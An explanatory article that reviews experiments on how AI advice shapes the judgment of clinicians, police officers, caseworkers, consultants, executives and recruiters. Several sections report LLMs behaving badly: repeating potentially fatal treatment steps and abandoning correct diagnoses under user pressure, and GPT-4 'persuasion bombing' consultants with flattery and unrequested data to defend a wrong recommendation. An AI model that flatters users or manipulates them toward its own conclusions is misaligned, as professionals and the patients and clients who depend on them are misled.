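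### When nobody says "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required clinicians to give a definite answer. In practice, a doctor who is unsure can order a test, ask a colleague or wait. Experiments with members of the public suggest that AI advice can make people less likely to admit they are unsure.

Valerio Capraro, a psychologist at the University of Milan-Bicocca, and his colleagues asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. According to IBM Think, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask an AI model declined to answer 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. Those with access to the AI answered 9.2% correctly and were much more confident.

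The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more interesting, because it also occurred when the advice appeared unrequested. Capraro and his colleagues suggest that people need less confidence to commit to an answer when one is already available, though the experiments didn't establish the cause. When participants earned money for correct answers and lost it for wrong ones, they sought or followed the advice less often, but those with AI still declined to answer far less often than those without it.

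Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, gave people reasoning puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Compared with people who had no AI, those with access to it were about 25 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Without the unaided group, the experiment would have shown only that accuracy was about 40 points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right. About 25 of those points were lost benefit, and 15 were harm. Some of the drops in accuracy measured among clinicians may also be mostly lost benefit.

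Unlike someone trying to remember a uniform, a clinician can examine a scan or a patient again, and a clinician's mistake may have worse consequences than losing a small payment. The film questions are closer to what a professional faces outside their own field, such as a GP looking at an unusual mole. Even then, professionals have a duty to refer patients whose problems are beyond their competence, and the lay participants had no comparable duty.

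Clinicians also seem to feel more confident with AI. In the lung pathology trial, average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10, and median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds. Much of the added confidence may have been justified, because accuracy also rose. Guo and colleagues did not report whether pathologists were also more confident on the 15 cases where the AI was wrong.

Küper and colleagues let participants express uncertainty on a slider but scored every answer from 41 to 60 as wrong, including answers from dermatologists who rightly found the image inconclusive. A better test for clinicians would let them order a biopsy or ask for a second opinion, and would count how often they did so, with and without the AI, on the cases the AI got wrong.

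## Experiments on advice that agrees with the professional's own view

An AI recommendation can do harm without changing anyone's answer. If a doctor wrongly suspects an ulcer and the AI also suggests one, the doctor has less reason to consider other causes. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals used an AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

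This suggests that professionals may use AI to confirm what they already think and ignore it otherwise, rather than defer to it generally. This pattern is known as selective adherence. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM* distinguishes confirmation bias, the uncritical acceptance of AI output that agrees with the clinician's intuition, from rejection bias, the dismissal of contradictory output without due consideration. If this account is right, the AI can show professionals an alternative and they still won't consider it. Warning them to distrust AI would then make matters worse, because they already dismiss the advice that could correct them.

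People can favour confirming evidence even without AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which 13% of psychiatrists searched mainly for information that supported their first diagnosis, and these psychiatrists were more likely to be wrong.

### Officials and police officers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. But this comparison can only detect a preference for the algorithm over the expert, and the result would have been the same if both groups had neglected the other evidence equally.

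The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This bias appeared when the prediction came from an algorithm, but it was no stronger than when the prediction came from an expert.

Only the third experiment recruited civil servants, and its 1,345 participants showed neither selective adherence nor automation bias. The best-known evidence for selective adherence in government therefore comes from people who were not recruited as officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that news coverage of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently made officials more alert to discrimination. In that scandal, the authorities' use of an algorithm had discriminatory results. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment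 couldn't test it.

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) looked at professional knowledge instead of stereotypes. The researchers gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three vignettes, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. Officers had to choose one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place police would normally favour. For example, cash machine robbers usually escape by fast car, so the place near the highway matched professional judgment. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the place police would favour and whether it gave a reason.

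On a scale from 1 to 7, officers' trust averaged about 5.3 when the recommendation matched professional judgment and 4.9 when it did not. Explanations made no statistically significant difference. For each extra point of trust in a recommendation, officers' odds of following it were just over a quarter higher.

Average trust in the unexpected recommendations was still well above the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought. They also never asked officers for their own choice before showing the advice. They had collected answers from a group that received no recommendation, which would have shown where officers go unaided, but they left that group out because it didn't test their hypotheses.

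Professionals can have good reason to trust advice more when it agrees with their own view. A doctor with good grounds for being 60% sure of an ulcer should trust an independent, 80%-accurate AI more when it says "ulcer" (86% likely to be right) than when it says "cirrhosis" (73%). Officers who know how robbers escape have similar grounds for doubting an AI that sends them away from the highway. To show bias, researchers would have to show that the gap in trust was larger than the officers' knowledge justified.

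### Psychologists and caseworkers

The same objection applies to *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), in which mental health professionals and psychology students saw a mock AI's patient assessments and triage advice. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that didn't match. Their scepticism would be reasonable if they were better diagnosticians, but self-rated expertise doesn't establish that. Acceptance is also a weak measure, since anyone who keeps their first diagnosis will count as accepting advice that repeats it.

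Rosbach and colleagues describe a study of decisions about whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. Staff used the AI's explanations to justify their initial decisions but did not abandon those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report similar behavior among child welfare workers in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* When a score differed from their own view, workers attributed the difference to the algorithm's emphasis on historical data and its ignorance of context, and they seldom changed their decision to match. They did not object to algorithms in principle, and they may often have been right about the context. But the same criticism also applies to scores that agree with the caseworker, which is a problem if workers raise it only when they disagree.

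In a field experiment by Arni and Körtner (2026), *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, caseworkers at public employment agencies received predictions of how long each job seeker would remain unemployed. They updated their beliefs and changed how much effort they put into different cases, though not in the way the agencies had intended. Selective adherence alone can't explain these changes in belief and effort.

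### Pathologists whose mistakes the AI shares

Rosbach and colleagues tried to measure confirmation when both the expert and the AI are wrong. Their data evidently come from the same tumour-cell experiment in which pathology experts anchored on the AI, so the two findings do not independently support each other.

The researchers kept only cases in which the expert was off by more than five percentage points both before and after seeing the advice. In 78 of these, the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first one and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, the AI's estimate was further away. A statistical model then estimated how much the final answer depended on each source:

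| AI's estimate | Weight on the AI | Weight on the expert's first estimate | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the first estimate, same direction of error | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| Further from the first estimate | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the greater weight experts gave to advice close to their own judgment as evidence of confirmation bias. The confidence scores are more worrying, because experts felt surer of wrong answers when the AI made the same error. But they had no way of knowing that the AI was wrong too, and agreement between two sources is normally a reason for confidence.

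The weights are less convincing. When two estimates nearly coincide, it is hard to model which of them the final answer followed. The researchers also filtered the two groups differently, requiring errors in the same direction only in the first. Their simpler measure of reliance showed a small gap, with 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. Because they dropped every case in which the expert ended up near the truth, the analysis can't show how often the AI's agreement stopped someone from correcting a mistake.

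The researchers expected a 10-second countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, but concluded that the countdown weakened it. Their evidence was that the initial gap between expert and AI predicted the final gap less strongly under time pressure (0.56 instead of 0.65). The same figures would result if experts always moved 35% of the way toward the AI without the countdown and 44% with it, leaving 65% and 56% of the gap. So the result may only mean that hurried experts relied more on the AI, whether or not it agreed with them.

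### Separating confirmation from deference

To compare the two accounts, a researcher needs each professional's first answer, and then has to vary whether the AI is right and whether it matches that answer. With two possible diagnoses, this gives four situations:

| | AI matches the first answer | AI contradicts the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Professional was right | Professional was wrong and should switch |
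| AI wrong | Professional was wrong, and the AI repeats the mistake | Professional was right and should stay |

The researcher can choose at random whether the AI agrees with the professional, but needs cases that professionals sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong to cover all four combinations of agreement and correctness.

In the right-hand column, people who always defer will switch in both cells, people who only seek confirmation will stay in both, and people who check carefully will switch only in the upper cell. Several of the experiments with wrong advice report switching rates for both cells. Küper's dermatologists seldom switched in either, roughly as the confirmation account predicts, although they may just have been reluctant to change any answer they had already given. The lung pathologists and Chanda's dermatology physicians switched much more often when the AI was right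 than when it was wrong, so neither group always deferred or ignored all advice that contradicted them.

Cases where the advice agrees with the professional are harder to study, because the final answer will usually be the same whichever account is true. Researchers have to look at what people did before answering, such as which tests they ordered, or compare them with a group that reconsiders the case without advice. Suppose 100 doctors make the same wrong diagnosis. If 15 of them would correct it after reconsidering without advice, but only 5 would after the AI agrees with it, the AI's agreement has prevented 10 corrections. Without that comparison, Rosenbacke's physicians may have made almost no revisions just because doctors rarely revise a recent diagnosis.

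### When the clinician's view is in the prompt

In the experiments above, the AI's answer didn't depend on what the professional thought. But a doctor who consults an LLM may type in a suspected diagnosis along with the symptoms, and that can change the answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight LLMs in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering, and ran each case 20 times per condition.

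The models received the case either alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, or with a flawed list. The flawed list left out the correct diagnosis, which the expert's list included, and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, some of them dangerous. The prompts with either list included an instruction to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

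The models still drew on the experts' lists. Two competent analyses of the same patient would be expected to overlap somewhat, so the relevant measure is how much the overlap increased when the models saw the list. Their answers shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 65.8% of runs when they had only the case, and in 93.5% when they also had the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

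With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. With the flawed list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21. GPT-4o, an older model, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The two averages are not a fair comparison of how much good input helps and bad input hurts. A model could improve with the expert's list just by copying the right answer from it, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge, while the flawed list left out the right answer but gave no reasons against it.

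The models also repeated next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues stress that a doctor may not notice, because the model presents the borrowed items as part of its own analysis. When they added a statement that the clinician was not confident, the three models they tried this on recovered most of the lost diagnoses and kept the benefit of expert input.

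Newer models can still be influenced this way, at least by patients. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) reports that after three turns of pressure, models changed their leading diagnosis to the patient's mistaken belief 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% when the belief was close to the truth. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the close belief in only 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, so a user's view can change the answer even when the model doesn't adopt it. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) proposes a stricter test that counts only cases the model initially got right, the same restriction researchers use to count harmful reversals in people.

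### When agreement is evidence and when it is an echo

Agreement is evidence to the extent that the AI would have disagreed if the professional had been wrong. Return to the doctor who is 60% sure of an ulcer and consults an LLM that is right 80% of the time when it works independently. Suppose that, in some share of cases, it simply repeats whatever diagnosis the doctor typed in:

| How often the LLM repeats the doctor | Probability of an ulcer if it agrees | Probability of an ulcer if it disagrees |
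|---|---|---|
| Never | 86% | 27% |
| Half the time | 69% | 27% |
| Always | 60% | It never disagrees |

When an LLM sometimes just repeats the doctor's opinion, its agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right. Its disagreement is not weakened, because an LLM that is repeating the doctor can't contradict the doctor. So someone who is reassured when such a system agrees and dismisses it when it disagrees is giving more weight to the less informative answer. The calculation assumes that the doctor's input affects the LLM's answer only when the LLM repeats it, which the results for GPT-5.6 Luna suggest is too simple.

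When an LLM agrees with a professional only after an argument, its agreement can be almost no evidence that the professional is right. When GPT-4o had chosen the wrong diagnosis and a simulated clinician argued for the right one, it switched every time. When it had chosen correctly and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it still switched 97% of the time. GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched in about 26% of the first kind of case and 6% of the second, so its agreement was better evidence, but models that switch this rarely also reject many good corrections.

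For models that conform readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the LLM's own list before telling it what the clinician thinks. This keeps the LLM from simply repeating the clinician's view, but the two can still make the same mistake for the same reason. When the lung pathologists worked alone, they were usually wrong on the cases their AI got wrong, so agreement on the hardest cases deserved less confidence than the AI's overall accuracy suggested. A doctor also chooses which findings to type in. If the prompt mentions the lawyer's old ulcer but leaves out his irregular liver, the LLM may well propose an ulcer without being told that the doctor suspects one.

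## Studies of consultants, executives and recruiters

Clinicians usually look for one correct diagnosis, but management consultants also have to come up with ideas and argue for them, so an AI can affect which options their clients hear about. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's staff at that level. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models, so at least the results about what the AI could and couldn't do are best read as history.

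### One task GPT-4 did well and one it got wrong

Every consultant first completed a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after short training in writing prompts. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because their results counted toward their bonuses and the firm told supervisors which consultants had done best.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They answered up to 18 questions, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The other half advised the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand than the spreadsheet alone did. The researchers had designed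 the case so that GPT-4 would choose the wrong brand.

The results below come from the 2026 journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality of answers (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
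| Brand case: how well argued (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, GPT-4 raised quality by about 32% on average. The 2023 working paper reported a gain of over 40%, but it used two graders per answer instead of three. Footwear design experts who graded all 18 questions found a gain of more than a third. When experts judged the shoe ideas one at a time and only for creativity, the gain was 12% to 14%.

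The brand case included a group that worked without AI, which several of the experiments with wrong medical advice lacked. About 16 in 100 consultants in that group chose the wrong brand, compared with about 35 in 100 of those using GPT-4, so the AI accounts for about 19 errors per 100 consultants. Nearly two-thirds of the consultants using GPT-4 still chose the right brand, even though the AI was misleading.

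It's less clear which behaviour failed in the others. The consultants with GPT-4 finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner, and they may have read the interviews hastily. But GPT-4 could also draft the memo for them, which would save time without making them think less. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say the consultants who did badly with the AI tended to adopt its output blindly and question it less.

Training seems to have made matters worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The training may have taught people to get more out of GPT-4 without teaching them when to doubt it. Trained consultants also copied more on the shoe task. The researchers scored how similar each answer was to the closest response GPT-4 had given that consultant, based on how many characters would have to change to turn one into the other. A score of 1 meant an exact copy, and the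 most common average score was about 0.87.

A consultant who accepted GPT-4's answer without checking it would get the same score as one who spent half an hour improving it through repeated prompts and then pasted the result. Consultants who copied more also earned higher grades on the shoe task, which GPT-4 was good at.

The last row of the table may matter most to the memo's reader. Graders judged only how clear, coherent and persuasive each argument was, without knowing which brand was right. GPT-4 improved the argument whether or not the conclusion was correct. After statistical adjustment, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, while right ones written without AI scored about 6. A manager who judged the memos by their reasoning alone would often have preferred the wrong brand, so AI could make it harder for a reviewer to catch the writer's mistake.

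The loss of 19 points comes from a single case, picked because GPT-4 failed at it, so it isn't an estimate of AI's effect on consulting in general. The researchers found such a case hard to design. Most participants were also early in their careers. A current model may well solve the brand case, but consultants would still need a way to know where it fails. The experiment suggests that familiarity with the work is not enough, since the tasks resembled ones the participants did regularly.

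### Better ideas that resembled each other

Consultants had to give at least ten ideas in answer to the first shoe question. To measure the variety of these ideas, Dell'Acqua and colleagues used software that turns the meaning of a text into 512 numbers, so that similar ideas get similar numbers. They compared each consultant's ideas with those of everyone else in the same group. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 were more alike than those from consultants without it. The researchers also asked ChatGPT the question in 100 separate sessions, and those ideas were the most alike.

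The similarity between consultants' ideas doesn't show that any one consultant considered fewer options. Everybody had to list ten or more ideas, and the measure compares different people's ideas, not the ideas within one person's list. A consultant could have asked GPT-4 for 50 ideas and thought hard about which ten to keep. Some of the similarity may come from GPT-4's phrasing, since describing two different shoes in the same style can raise their similarity score.

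The reduced variety matters more to the firm than to the consultant. Suppose ten consultants each submit ten ideas, and the firm wants the best one. If the lists hardly overlap, it has nearly 100 ideas to choose from. If only 40 are distinct, the higher average quality has to make up for having 60 fewer ideas. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not establish whether the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety, because they measured the quality of whole lists rather than each person's best idea. Their study also covered one afternoon of shoe design, so it cannot show whether whole professions converge when they share an AI.

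### What happened when consultants challenged GPT-4

The company platform logged every prompt and response, so the researchers could see how consultants questioned GPT-4 on the brand case. Some asked it to check its analysis or explain its logic. Others pointed out contradictions, or disagreed and asked it to reconsider. An open-minded professional would ideally question a recommendation in these ways.

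Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues analysed these conversations in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the study covered 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output and a log of 4,339 prompts. When challenged, GPT-4 typically argued further for its original answer, first by adding statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion. It responded to further questions with a wider mix of arguments. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

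They sorted the tactics in GPT-4's responses into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

| Appeal | What GPT-4's responses did |
|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for an error but treated it as minor, displayed calculations, or blamed the user for not supplying data |
| Logic (logos) | Added comparisons and precise-looking figures, or reframed the analysis to support the same conclusion |
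| Emotion (pathos) | Echoed the user's wording, told users they were right, wrote of "we", and expressed confidence about the outcome |

These categories describe how a response argues, not whether it is sound. An honest analyst who had checked a figure and found it correct would also show the calculation, which could count as an appeal to credibility under this scheme. It is more telling that GPT-4 kept its conclusion when the conclusion was wrong.

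Published accounts disagree about how many consultants took part. Walsh gives 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. In the brand case, 244 consultants had GPT-4, 125 with training and 119 without, so the 72 are probably the members of that group who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The 4,339 prompts probably came from all 244, about 18 each, because the 72 alone would have had to send about 60 each in roughly half an hour.

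If this reading is right, about 70% of the consultants with GPT-4 never tried to validate its output in the conversation. Some may have gone back to the spreadsheet and interviews instead, which would arguably have been the better check but wouldn't appear in the chat log.

Downes (2026), a writer on learning and technology, doubts that the case had a correct answer, and says a business student might defend a choice against a professor in much the same way. The journal version of the BCG experiment describes one brand as objectively correct, and BCG consultants graded the answers. Their grading shows only who picked the brand that the case's designers intended. Better evidence for a correct answer is that 84.5% of the consultants working without AI chose that brand from the same materials.

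Downes's stronger objection is that LLMs imitate how people respond when told to "validate" an answer, which is to defend it. A consultant who asks an LLM to justify a recommendation, rather than to find what is wrong with it, may get only a justification. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the wording of the challenge.

The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the extra arguments changed anyone's mind. To test that, the researchers would have to give some consultants GPT-4's usual replies and others a plain report of what a check had found, then count how many in each group stayed with the wrong brand. The researchers also deliberately used a case that GPT-4 got wrong. On a case it got right, the same persistence would have kept consultants from abandoning a good answer.

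### Whether later models do the same

Downes's third objection is that the model is old. Research on later LLMs has often found the opposite fault, that they agree with users too readily. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, cite Stanford research in which 11 models approved of users' actions substantially more often than other people did. In the simulated clinical arguments, GPT-4o almost always gave in, even when it was right.

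Both faults make it hard to learn anything by challenging an LLM. Suppose a professional thinks an LLM's answer is 70% likely to be correct and argues for another one, which is right whenever the LLM is wrong. The switching rates from the clinical arguments then imply the following:

| Model and reaction | Probability that its first answer was right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o gives way | 69% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning gives way | 35% |
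| GPT-5 with extended reasoning holds firm | 75% |

GPT-5 stuck to its answer in about three-quarters of the cases where it was wrong, so its persistence was only weak evidence that an answer was right. A professional who treated that persistence as confirmation would be making the same mistake as the consultants, even though GPT-5 is a much better model than the one they used.

These simulations didn't record how GPT-5 argued, so they don't show whether it uses the tactics that Randazzo and colleagues found. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes one of those tactics, in which GPT-4 flooded consultants with data and analyses they hadn't requested. Experiments on political issues by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this tactic works. The Decoder reports that in these experiments, which included leading models of early 2025, LLMs with instructions to supply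 many facts and much evidence were 27% more persuasive than those with a basic prompt. But those LLMs had instructions to persuade, and the participants were not professionals with a file of evidence to consult.

Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and using a separate LLM as a critic. Ferrazzi and Smith suggest validating important work in a different session or with a second model. Either would keep the first LLM's arguments out of the check, though a second model could still make the same error. Randazzo and colleagues did not test these remedies.

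### Executives who asked ChatGPT or each other

Colleagues can challenge a professional who hasn't thought to question the AI. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders compared advice from peers with advice from AI in an experiment they described in Harvard Business Review in 2025. More than 300 managers and executives looked at the recent share price of the chip maker Nvidia and forecast what it would be a month later. Some then discussed their forecasts with each other, while others consulted ChatGPT. Finally, everyone made a new forecast.

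The executives who had used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident than those who had talked to colleagues, and their forecasts were worse. The accuracy result is weak evidence, however many people took part, because all the forecasts were for one stock, Nvidia, over one month. If Nvidia had risen sharply that month, the more optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate.

The difference in confidence doesn't depend on how the share price moved. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, authoritative answers reassured executives, while colleagues were usefully sceptical. Discussion also exposes people to a range of forecasts. An executive who expects a price of $130 and hears colleagues say $110 and $150 has reason to be less sure of the estimate, but not to change it. A single answer from ChatGPT doesn't show how much informed people disagree unless the user asks.

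The experiment therefore varied both the source of the advice (people or an AI) and the number of opinions (several or one). One confident colleague might have had the same effect as ChatGPT, and an LLM that made the case for both a high and a low price might have had the same effect as a discussion. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group advised by such a colleague and another advised by such an LLM.

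### Recruiters and the applicants they overlook

A recruiter who can't study all 200 applications benefits from a ranking but can easily miss a good applicant near the bottom. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who later led the BCG experiment, had 181 working recruiters assess job applications with the help of either a better or a worse AI. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, spent less time and effort on each application, and more often selected the applicant the AI recommended.

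Putting in less effort is sensible when advice is good, as the formal models predict. But a recruiter who cared only about accuracy need not become less accurate with better advice, because they could still put in the same effort as before. So the recruiters with the better AI either overestimated it or valued the time they saved more than the accuracy they lost. Either way, an employer who bought the more accurate system would have got worse decisions.

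Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, recorded how participants searched through job applicants, but the participants were not professionals. About 90% of the 93 were full-time students, mostly of psychology. For each of two jobs, they saw ten applicants on a dashboard, in an order that supposedly came from an AI, and had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five. The researchers had placed two applicants too high and one too low in each order. Participants could spot these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

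For the first job, 36 participants viewed the top-ranked applicant most often, when an even spread would have given each applicant about nine. For the second job, 20 did. In 31 of the 186 decisions, the participant opened no detailed profile, and all 31 selections contained errors. In the other decisions, participants who spread their attention evenly across applicants chose better ones, partly because they also looked at more information.

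Malin and colleagues interpret the uneven attention as status quo bias, a preference for whatever option is already in place. But everyone saw a ranking, so the experiment can't show how people would have searched without one. Readers often start at the top of a list, even an alphabetical one. It also makes sense to look hardest at the most likely candidates when only five can go through. Even search is linked to good choices but may not be what improves them, since careful people may do both. The search pattern and the other factors in the analysis together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in choice quality.

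Some participants read beforehand that they were legally responsible for their decision and would have to justify it. Others read a warning that the system could make errors. Neither message changed how strongly searching evenly was associated with better choices. The warning led people to open more profiles, but the reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on how many they opened. The warning's effect is mildly encouraging for employers, who can describe a system's weaknesses more easily than they can make people feel accountable.

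A ranking can also be biased against a whole group of applicants. In a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues, 528 online participants, who were not professional recruiters, chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs. They chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When simulated LLM recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, following severely biased recommendations in up to about 90% of cases.

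This failure differs somewhat from ignoring an interview that contradicts a spreadsheet, because the applicants were equally qualified. A participant could reasonably use the AI to break a tie in any one decision, and reading the résumés more closely would not have revealed a better candidate. The bias was visible in the pattern across many recommendations, which someone who makes only a few choices is unlikely to notice.

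## Experiments that change the order or form of the advice

An employer can't easily make its staff more open-minded, but it can choose when and in what form they see an AI recommendation. Researchers can test whether those choices matter by randomly assigning similar people to receive the same advice at different times or in different forms. If one group then searches more for alternatives, the timing or form is at least part of the cause. The results are seldom this easy to interpret, because changing the form of advice usually changes its content too.

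### One recommendation or several options

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether less directive advice protects independent thought. This seems plausible because a doctor who sees three options has to choose between them and can't simply accept a single recommendation. The participants were 228 critical care physicians in the United States, 92% of whom had worked in intensive care for more than five years.

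Each physician read vignettes of four to six patients with sepsis, drawn from real hospital records, and decided how to treat each patient over the next four hours. They chose from 14 to 16 treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Five specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers called a choice optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

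The AI looked up the 100 most similar records in a database and compared the death rates under each treatment. One group of physicians saw the treatment with the lowest rate, a second saw two or three treatments with low rates, and a third saw one to three treatments with the highest rates, labelled as options to avoid. Each physician also treated one randomly chosen patient without AI.

The researchers picked the kinds of cases that the AI handled badly. Across 6,928 past patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had given. That advantage disappeared among patients with many abnormal test results and among those for whom very different treatments seemed plausible.

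| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Several options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation chose better than those given options to avoid, the only statistically significant difference between the groups. The single recommendation's advantages over no AI (p = 0.077) and over several options (p = 0.14) could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that AI advice in any form improved decisions. In the analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, which used the specialists' full seven-point ratings, the difference between a single recommendation and options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049).

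The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is harder to dismiss. Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, so they must often have not followed poor advice.

The share of participants who chose exactly the AI's treatment rose from 8.0% without AI to 26.8% with it. The rise was similar whether the advice was good or poor, which suggests some over-reliance. Many others chose a treatment one step away on the grid, such as the same fluids with an extra vasopressor, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "advice adaptation". The share who chose these neighbouring treatments rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor (p = 0.09) and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away.

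One patient was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, whose blood pressure was still very low after a litre of fluid. Physicians were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan, adding a vasopressor only if fluid did not work, when the screen showed an AI recommendation. The AI could not have proposed that plan, because none of the 12 treatments it compared was conditional.

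The researchers think disagreement with the AI led physicians to reassess the patient. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the others to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder or look at the case again. Five of those seven had seen a single recommendation.

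A simpler explanation is that physicians moved one step toward the AI's treatment without judging its quality. When the advice was good, almost half of them would already have been one step away, so they would have ended up choosing the AI's treatment. When the advice was poor, most would have started further away, so one step would have left them next to it. That would produce the same pattern as selective adaptation. It would also have improved their choices, because the best treatments often happened to be close to the AI's poor ones. With only six patients, this could be luck. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data.

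The less directive formats did not make physicians more discerning. When the options to consider were good, the share of physicians who chose one rose from 29.7% to 57.2%, and when the options were poor, it rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. Some physicians in this group complained that the options contradicted each other. The options to avoid were often treatments that hardly anyone would have chosen anyway. When the AI warned against a good treatment, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

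These results cast some doubt on the idea that less directive advice protects independent thought, and on the remedy once suggested for the pilots, which was to show them the best route in each direction. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that physicians can understand a single recommendation with little effort and so have more attention left for the patient, whereas several options make them puzzle over the AI.

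However, the three groups received different information as well as different formats, because a list of dangerous treatments contains different advice from a list of promising ones. The researchers also recorded what physicians chose, not what they considered. So the trial shows that experienced specialists can depart from a single recommendation, but it doesn't show that they search more widely when they get one.

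### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving out the recommendation. He imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster tells you the right decision and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most AI advice is like Bluster's and should often be more like Prudence's, an approach he calls "evaluative AI".

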